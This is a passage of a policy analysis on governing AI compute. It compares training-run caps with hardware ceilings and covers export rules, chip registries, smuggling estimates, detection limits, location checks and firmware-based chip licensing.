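In January 2026, BIS opened a legal route for selling China the H200, a chip with more memory than the H100 and about the same speed. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions: total shipments to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American users, and buyers may not let unauthorised outsiders use the chips remotely. This is a kind of hardware ceiling, but it limits shipments instead of holdings and rises with American sales. Some researchers estimate that it would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, about twenty times the allowance that the Diffusion rule gave to countries with much better relations with the United States. The conditions Tang and Tran describe include no limit on the size of a training run.

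The United States could still add a second limit by regulating cloud computing. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to renting chips over the internet, but it had not become law as of February 2026. Tang and Tran report that proposals for using such a power often rely on thresholds for the scale or duration of a customer's computing. Such a threshold would work much like a cap on individual training runs for foreign customers, on top of the limits on selling them chips.

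The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from September 2026 that has not become law, would go much further than any export rule. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems as those that match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary gives no FLOP figure or number of chips for either measure. Chips are involved only indirectly, through export controls meant to stop superintelligence abroad. Like Plan A's capability ceiling, the ban would be hard to apply before training.

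### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, which triggers the duties described earlier. The Commission can change this threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating a model itself, restricting its sale in the EU, and fining the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could make an oversized run a bad investment, because the developer might lose a large market for the finished model. But the Act doesn't require owners to register their chips, so if a developer understates its compute, the Commission has no list of clusters to check the figure against. The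 American executive order would have supplied such a list.

### How far practice tests a layered design

These cases show that lawyers can write both kinds of limit into enforceable rules, and that a regulator can convert chips of different speeds into a single unit. They provide very little evidence about cheating. As Ansari notes, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them. The Diffusion rule would have given inspectors access to records and sites, which might have produced the first real evidence on whether companies were counting their chips honestly and asking permission for their large runs.

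The politics of a treaty would also be different. The Diffusion rule used America's control of the chip supply to restrict other countries, and it still lasted only four months. *A Narrow Path* and the MIRI draft would require the United States to accept a cap on its own companies' training runs, which neither the executive order nor the Diffusion rule attempted.

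## How must the two numbers fit together?

A hardware ceiling backs up a run cap only if the hardware it permits would take a very long time to reach the cap. Rearranging the formula for run size gives that time:

time to reach the cap (seconds) = cap (FLOP) ÷ (permitted speed (FLOP/s) × utilisation)

### Time to reach the cap

Scher and colleagues used this calculation to justify allowing 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities. They assumed that the chips would train at 8-bit precision, where an H100 is twice as fast as at 16 bits, and would achieve half their top speed. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP each second, reaching the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban at 10^24 FLOP in two years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (2025) adds that a two-year run would be longer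 than any before it and that somebody might detect it.

Such a long run is also a poor plan while training methods keep improving. A cheater with 16 chips and a fixed deadline can start now with today's methods or later with better ones. If methods improve threefold a year, the best result comes from starting about 11 months before the deadline. If a treaty stopped research on them, waiting would gain nothing and a two-year run would make more sense.

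The two limits fit together more loosely for post-training. The same 16 chips would reach the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so someone who downloaded a strong open-weight model could break the ban on unmonitored hardware.

The division is easy for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* because both set their hardware limits in FLOP/s. At full utilisation, hardware running at 10^19 FLOP/s takes 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years, to reach 10^27 FLOP, and hardware running at 10^20 FLOP/s takes 116 days. Utilisation of 50% would double these times, but training at 8 bits would bring them back to the original figures if the authority measured speed at 16 bits. The figures below therefore also hold for the more realistic case of 50% utilisation and 8-bit training.

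| Design | Permitted hardware | Limit on training | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 H100e, unmonitored | 10^22 FLOP (approval) | 7 days |
| MIRI draft | 16 H100e, unmonitored | 10^23 FLOP (ban on post-training) | 73 days |
| MIRI draft | 16 H100e, unmonitored | 10^24 FLOP (ban) | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s, without a licence | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 3.2 years |
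| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 FLOP/s, with a licence | 10^27 FLOP (ban) | 3.2 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP/s, without a licence | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 116 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 FLOP/s, with a licence | 10^27 FLOP (ban) | 116 days |

The hardware limit in *A Narrow Path* would be an obstacle even to a licensed company, since few developers would wait three years for one model. Aguirre's limit is a much weaker obstacle, because a company with the largest permitted system could reach the threshold for banned training runs in under four months. The authority would have to rely on the approval process to stop it.

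Both proposals look much stricter for someone who never applies for a hardware licence. Such a person would need 317 years to reach the 10^27 FLOP ban at 10^17 FLOP/s, or 32 years at Aguirre's 10^18 FLOP/s. These times are far longer than MIRI's two years mainly because the ban starts at a thousand times more compute than MIRI's. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a training run would reach MIRI's ban in 116 days.

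### Ceilings that don't bind

Suppose the company with 50,000 H100s links its ten buildings and faces a run cap of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in Biden's executive order. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it would reach the cap in about two months, so a ceiling of 50,000 chips would do almost nothing to enforce that cap. The ceiling would have to be about 4,000 chips for the run to take two years.

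The largest sites are far beyond this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the biggest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, it could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 11 minutes and 10^27 in eight days. MIRI's 16-chip limit wouldn't apply to such a site once its owner had declared it, so enforcement there would depend entirely on inspectors approving runs in advance and monitoring the chips continuously. Daily checks would be too infrequent to catch a run before it passed 10^24 FLOP.

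Small clusters can also be combined for a large training run. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, costing about $50 million in total at 2025 prices, would together reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if linking them caused no delay. Slow connections would lengthen the run, and how much depends on how well low-communication training works. The draft's definition of a cluster rules out this kind of pooling, and owners may not split up a cluster or rotate chips among sites to stay below the limit. But somebody has to notice the pooling, because each cluster viewed alone appears to be two years away from a violation.

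### Number formats and memory

If a run cap counted everything in 16-bit equivalents, a developer could perform twice as many operations by training at 8 bits. Scher and colleagues avoid this by calculating a run's size both in 16-bit equivalents and in the format the developer used, then taking the higher figure. A run of 10^24 operations at 8 bits therefore counts as 10^24 operations rather than 5 × 10^23.

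Their hardware ceiling has no matching correction. It counts an H100 as one unit, based on either its 16-bit speed or the Diffusion rule's measure, which is speed multiplied by bits. An H100's rating stays the same when it switches to 8 bits, but it approaches the run cap twice as fast. Sixteen H100s would need four years to reach the cap at 16 bits and two years at 8. If a later chip had the same rating and could train at 4 bits, 16 of them would need one year. An authority therefore has to base its calculation on the fastest format that works for training, and check it again whenever developers adopt a new one.

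The speed limits that Koopmanschap and Barten report for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* don't include a numerical precision. A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s means about 10,000 H100s at 16 bits but only about 5,000 at 8 bits, so a treaty would have to specify the precision.

Memory matters because chips have to hold a model while they train it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at around one terabyte, and training needs memory for other data too. The MIRI draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s, would make it hard to train or post-train such a model on one unmonitored cluster, though smaller models would still fit.

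For some chips, the memory limit is stricter than the speed limit. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an unmonitored cluster could contain only nine, which would need about three and a half years to reach the amount of training computation that is banned. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit mainly to hinder illicit training across several small clusters. Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough to deal with that threat. If it isn't, governments could lower the number of chips allowed in an unmonitored cluster, but tracking chips would be harder and more intrusive.

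### Falling compute requirements

Even a well-matched pair of numbers has to fall as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold in a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to fall to 3.3 × 10^23 to give the same protection. If the ceiling stayed at 16 chips, an unmonitored cluster could reach the new cap in eight months instead of two years. To keep it at two years, the ceiling would have to fall to about five chips.

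The threefold figure, which Scher and colleagues use, comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covered the pre-training of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

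More recent estimates that include post-training tend to be higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher tracked the least training compute used to reach each of several capability levels between 2023 and 2025. It fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how Scher averaged the levels. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

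Scher's method is fragile. Its rates for single capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, so one critic called it unreliable. But the same critic agreed that three was too low, and forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold over the next year. Ten seems a better planning figure than three, though a treaty would have to work at either rate. The table shows how quickly MIRI's two numbers would have to fall to maintain the same protection.

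| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap and ceiling after one year | Cap and ceiling after two years | Time until the ceiling reaches one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP; 5.3 H100e | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP; 1.8 H100e | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 FLOP; 1.6 H100e | 10^22 FLOP; 0.16 H100e | 14 months |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10^22 FLOP; 0.8 H100e | 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP; 0.04 H100e | 11 months |

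At the tenfold rate, after two years the ban would have to start at 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training runs currently start to need approval. A single H100 would then be well over the hardware limit. Barnett expects compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Falling prices also make the ceiling harder to maintain. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued, 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $225,000 in 2027. The ceiling was supposed to be far above what an ordinary person owns, but that would gradually stop being true.

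The drift might be slower under a treaty. Scher's estimate measures how fast developers catch up with capabilities that others have already reached, partly by training on the outputs of existing models. That is the relevant rate for a treaty meant to stop anyone else from matching today's best systems. But MIRI mainly wants to prevent systems far beyond today's, and the relevant rate for that is how fast methods improve at the frontier, which is harder to measure. Ho notes that learning from an existing model reduces the compute needed to reproduce its capabilities but doesn't let a developer go beyond them with the same compute.

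Some improvements also help large runs much more than small ones. Ho describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, a cheater with a small cluster gains less from it than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap, and Ho thinks much of the measured progress came from better data instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers facing a long-term limit on compute might learn to make increasingly good use of small runs.

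The MIRI draft would restrict research to stop the drift. Runs that need approval may use only techniques on an official list, so inspectors could catch a developer using a forbidden new method in a declared facility, but not on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2. A secret advance of that size would let 16 unmonitored chips do two years' worth of training in about 100 days, with no gradual trend beforehand as a warning.

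MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available before the agreement, or with 10^22 FLOP and methods developed illegally afterwards. When it published them in November 2025, it imagined that an agreement might take effect in one to two years. One year has now passed. On Ho's central estimate, 10^24 FLOP can now achieve about what 10^25 FLOP could then, so negotiators who wanted the original level of caution would have to start with lower thresholds.

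### The dispute over 16 chips

One critic of the MIRI draft argued that a limit of 16 chips was too low. The critic estimated that the largest training runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation. Since runs of that size hadn't caused a catastrophe, the critic thought a limit would be strict enough if matching one took about 50 years. After allowing for a tenfold improvement in methods, the critic arrived at a limit of 64 H100s.

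MIRI replied that its lower run cap largely explained the difference. It also recommended assuming 8-bit training, which would cut the critic's figure of 50 years to 25. 64 chips would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in only six months. The two sides can't settle the number of chips until they agree on what size of run is dangerous, because 64 is too many under MIRI's cap and 16 is needlessly strict if runs as large as today's biggest are allowed.

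Neither side can show where that is. The critic's argument relies on models that have already proved tolerable, which are weak evidence about more capable ones. The allowance for better methods is also small, because a tenfold improvement takes about two years at the threefold rate and one year on Ho's estimate. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and recommends braking. That supports a low cap, but not 10^24 in particular. MIRI's popular book suggested a stricter hardware limit of eight advanced chips, which would double the time needed to reach the ban, from two years to four.

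Whether the limit is 64 chips or eight, the calculation also assumes that a cheater would use the largest unmonitored cluster the rules allow, when a cheater would actually use the largest one inspectors couldn't find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. A hidden cluster of 100 would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, and one of 1,000 would take 12 days. A higher cap on training would be easier to enforce, since even 10,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. MIRI recognises that larger runs are easier to notice but deliberately gave this little weight. However, if models trained with far less than 10^27 FLOP turn out to be dangerous, a cap at that level won't prevent them.

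## How well can a hardware ceiling be checked?

The claim that a hardware ceiling is easier to check than a limit on training runs is largely true for unsold chips, but much less true for the millions already in use. An authority has to track new chips from the factory, find the existing ones, and confirm that each declared facility holds what its owner reported. Checking what the declared chips are doing is part of approving training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding existing chips is the task most likely to fail, because it gets much harder as the permitted cluster gets smaller.

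### Tracking new chips

A chip registry lists every chip with its serial number, owner and location. A custody record adds each transfer, from the chip factory through packaging and server assembly to the data centre. If one company records sending a chip and the next never records receiving it, the authority knows which two companies to question.

The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to track. TSMC dominates manufacturing, only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would be technically sufficient today, and that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. A low ceiling is not much harder to check than a high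 one, because the authority tracks each chip individually, although a small batch is easier to steal in transit.

However, they assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. American export controls show how large those problems can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

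Epoch AI estimated this flow in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or missing. Epoch AI reduced this number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that only 10–80% of smuggling comes to light, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, which gives about 700,000. The 660,000 figure is a weighted blend of the two.

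An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, well inside Epoch AI's range. Both estimates draw on an older one by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so their agreement is only limited confirmation. Customs data provide a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap suggests that chips leaked, but an inspector couldn't use it to find where they are now.

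All this happened without a global registry, and while reselling the banned chips was legal inside China. A treaty that China joined and enforced would change both. Some of the failures also look avoidable. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a Bangkok firm called OBON that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A registry that compared each order with the buyer's power supply would have caught this. Grunewald notes that in most such cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had a clear use for.

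A registry is more useful the earlier it starts. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, then within one year of a registry starting, chips sold since the start would make up 60% of all AI computing power ever sold, and within two years, 84%. Starting a year later would leave about 2.5 times as much unregistered computing power to find.

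### Finding existing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the detection methods in the eight proposals and used existing data to judge the facility size at which each method stops working. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It had identified the facilities that house about 3 million, or 15%. (The paper calls these chips, but Epoch AI's figures are in H100-equivalents.) Of the 4.5 million without a traced owner, 1.12 million are attributed to China and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would reduce the unexplained part to roughly a million.

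The 15% understates what a government could do, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, using public documents and satellite images. A government could order every known owner to say where its chips are. The totals are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes an April 2026 correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total, made because some of Oracle's chips had not been subtracted from the "other" category in the ownership data. That error is more than three times the 1.5% that *AI 2040: Plan A* expects governments to miss.

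When there is no paper trail, inspectors can look for the data centre itself. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs conspicuous equipment to remove it. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but draw about 10 megawatts, and operators use cooling towers or large water-cooled plants at that power level. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

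A site with 1,000 H100s can be cooled by air-cooled machines like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning, so almost nothing distinctive is visible from above.

The evidence for 10 megawatts as the limit of satellite detection is thin. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to tell data centres from other buildings. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. It was not tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit also depends on power rather than the number of chips. If newer chips needed half as much electricity for the same speed, a 10-megawatt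 site could hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

Electricity records can narrow the search, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a large hospital. A site drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100s, would not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace. Vibration sensors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but only from nearby. Combining methods helps because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power.

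These limits apply when nobody is trying to hide hardware. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated, so the range is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. Even the low end would be serious under the MIRI draft, because 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit on training compute in little more than a day.

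### Enforcing a limit of 16 chips

MIRI's ceiling for unmonitored clusters is 16 H100-equivalents, 625 times lower than the 10,000 that satellites can reliably find. Sixteen H100s draw roughly 16 kilowatts, so a search from the air won't find them. Governments would instead have to make undeclared clusters illegal, obtain customer lists from sellers, visit buyers who hadn't declared anything, and rely on whistleblowers.

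Sales records can help trace AI hardware. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings about banned Nvidia servers that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, was renting. According to the filings, the servers belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a company owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the servers could still be traced after passing through two companies in unrelated businesses.

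But small clusters generally leave fewer traces and have fewer workers who might report them. The method also assumes the government wants to enforce the rule. A government that is itself hiding chips controls the local inspectors and can punish whistleblowers. Its rivals would have to rely on foreign sellers' records, their own spies, and the right to inspect suspicious sites.

### Confirming what a declared facility holds

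Declared facilities should be the easy part, because inspectors know where to go and can compare the chips in the building with the registry. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a company has declared 50,000 chips and secretly removed 1% of them. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 16 chips were missing, the inspector would have to check about 8,500 to have the same chance. A very low ceiling on unmonitored chips therefore makes declared sites more work to check as well.

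The dispute over Megaspeed shows how an audit can go wrong. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. But Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

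Nvidia was checking its own customer, so it had the sales records but also a commercial interest in the result. Treaty inspectors would be more independent, but they would still have to count chips in storage as well as those in use. They would also have to visit without warning, because an owner with notice could borrow chips to replace any that were missing.

### Checking location by signal delay

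Between visits, an authority could check chips remotely. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. The server measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, this gives an upper limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within one millisecond, it is within 150 kilometres of that server. It is usually much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and network equipment adds more delay. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Timing replies to several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

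Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not a declared facility from a nearby warehouse. A well-resourced adversary might also be able to fake a chip's location, for instance if it had obtained the secret key. An unplugged chip doesn't reply, so the authority would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to visit.

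Location checks don't show who is using a chip. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal, and those servers would have passed any location test.

Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, which estimates location from communication delays and server operating data (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The records are for BIS audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

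Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which is a small start when Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement. Voltgrid News also reports that the signed replies work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which would leave out the H100. Other manufacturers would need their own version. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

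### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would make checks on exported chips compulsory. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden. The department could choose location software or periodic on-site audits, so the Act could take full effect without requiring any chip to report its location. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random, which would give owners time to prepare. That seems right, and predictable audits would undermine the kind of sampling described above.

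The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it, but "untested" is hard to reconcile with software that already covers 100,000 chips.

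The Act had not become law by 4 December 2026, but it was close. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. The Act would apply to chips sent abroad and would not limit how many anyone may hold. A ceiling that also bound American companies would need similar checks inside the United States.

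### What size of ceiling can be enforced, and against whom?

In a country that enforces the rules, checking whether an ordinary company complies with the limit depends more on records than on satellites. A ceiling as low as 16 chips looks feasible for servers sold after a registry begins, because the seller knows who bought each one. It is less secure for older chips, which may have had several owners. Nobody has tried this at scale, so even the optimistic case is based on how registries should work in theory.

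A ceiling is harder to enforce on companies whose government tolerates cheating. Public allegations account for less than half of the smuggling in Epoch AI's central estimate, despite years of work by American investigators and journalists. Satellites could probably find undisguised sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, but China has many lawful data centres, and someone would have to go inside them to see which chips they contain.

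Open methods can't give much confidence in any ceiling below about 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is hiding a project. Intelligence agencies may do better, but how much better isn't public. *Keep the Future Human* would ban hardware above that size. *A Narrow Path* would ban it starting at 10,000, where satellites can help only if nobody is disguising the site. The two proposals would require licenses at far lower thresholds, 1,000 and 100. In a treaty between the United States and China, those thresholds and MIRI's 16-chip limit would mainly be promises by each government to police its own companies, and neither could be sure the other was keeping its promises.

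## Can chips be made to stop without a licence?

Engineers know how to design an AI chip that stops unless an authority keeps renewing its permission to run, but nobody has built one secure enough for a treaty between rivals. Such chips would strengthen a hardware ceiling, because a smuggled chip would become useless even if inspectors never found it. They would do less for a run cap, because enforcing one requires adding up the work that thousands of chips do on one model, and a licence only limits how long each chip works.

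### A licence for one chip

The simplest published design for offline licensing is an update to a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes that a regulator issue each chip a small file containing three numbers: how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal timer) the chip may run for, the chip's ID, and a licence number that rises with each new licence. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The firmware holds a matching public key, which can confirm the signature but can't create one.

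When the chip starts up, it looks for a stored licence that has a valid signature, names that chip, and has a higher number than any licence it has used before. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no work. Otherwise, it records the licence number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter that counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

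Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 a little over six days at about 1.8 billion cycles a second. The chips don't need an internet connection to be licensed. The owner of an isolated data centre could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator, and Al Ramiah and colleagues note that licences could arrive on physical media.

Three security features keep the owner from simply removing the meter. Secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware before the chip starts. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older signed version that had no meter. The chip stores the number of the oldest version it will accept, and that number can only go up. Protected memory stores the chip's identity and the number of the last licence it used. An owner who could rewrite that memory could erase the record and reuse one licence forever.

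According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has secure boot and rollback protection, and rollback protection requires some protected memory. Petrie therefore thought that existing H100s could support licensing, but didn't know how much of that memory was free. There might be only tens or hundreds of spare bits, and recording each licence would use up at least one. With 100 spare bits and a five-year working life, each licence would have to last about 18 days.

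An authority that discovered a forbidden run and stopped renewing 18-day licences would usually be far too late to stop it. At 50% utilisation, 50,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit for a single run, in about 11 hours. Owners could also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests issuing new ones only after a chip has provided proof that it used up the old ones. Another version avoids the memory problem by having the chip generate a random number for each request. The regulator signs a licence valid only for that number, and can make the licence as short as it likes.

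### Why the meter is not a run cap

If our company with 50,000 H100s uses one of Petrie's example licences on each chip, the chips perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation before the licences run out. The meters would show the same reading whether the company had trained one model with 14 times the compute that MIRI allows, trained thousands of small models, or spent the week answering customers' questions.

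Issuing fewer licences would limit a company's total compute over a period, but to cap a training run, the regulator needs a compute total for each model. About 3,700 licences would allow 10^24 FLOP in total, so no run could pass MIRI's limit on those licences alone. But the company would also have to stop serving its customers after half a day, and when the next batch arrived, it could load a saved copy of a half-trained model and continue training.

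To keep such a total, somebody has to know which chips were used to train the model and carry the figure across every pause and restart. If the developer began with an existing model, the total also has to include the compute used to train it. Chips could sign reports of their own activity, but the developer might hand over reports from only some of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore says that an auditor also needs to know how the developer configured the cluster and which devices it included.

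The authority must also tell training from inference, and the available meters can do this only roughly. O'Gara and colleagues list several things a chip could count, including matrix multiplications, memory traffic, energy and data sent to other chips. Heavy traffic between chips can mean that they are training a model together or running one too big for a single chip. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that chips could require explicit permission to switch from inference to training. This would help as long as nobody could disguise training as inference.

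Nvidia tried something similar in 2021. It began selling gaming chips that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, so that miners would leave them for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its software that removed the limit on one model. By the middle of 2022, mining software could get around the limiter completely, without anyone having to open a chip.

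Petrie expects licensing to be simpler than the mining limiter because a licence doesn't have to recognise what the chip is doing. That is a fair point, but a run cap does have to recognise training, which is harder. The accidental release shows a risk for both licensing and run caps. Petrie notes that if a manufacturer signs one faulty version of the firmware, any chip that hasn't since moved to a newer version can keep using it indefinitely.

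### Receipts that follow the model

The most developed answer is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed for agreements between governments. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through this secure processor, which could read, encrypt, sign or block them.

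The secure processor would attach a receipt to each result that leaves the chip, showing how much computation went into it. When another chip used that result, that chip's secure processor would add the new computation and pass on an updated receipt. Anyone with the final model could then trace its receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the computation used.

The addition has to avoid counting shared training twice. Suppose two groups of chips start with copies of a model that took 10^23 FLOP to train, and each group uses another 10^22 FLOP to train its copy before the copies are merged. The merged model took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total, but adding the two receipts would give 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP because both include the original 10^23.

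FlexHEG could also enforce the cap. An "interlock" would prevent the AI chip from carrying out any instruction the secure processor hadn't permitted. If combining several results would take a model over the limit, the secure processor would block that step. A developer with approval for a larger run would receive a licence that raised the limit on its chips. The authority wouldn't need to learn how the model works, because the secure processor can reduce the record to a signed statement that a particular model took less than a given number of FLOP.

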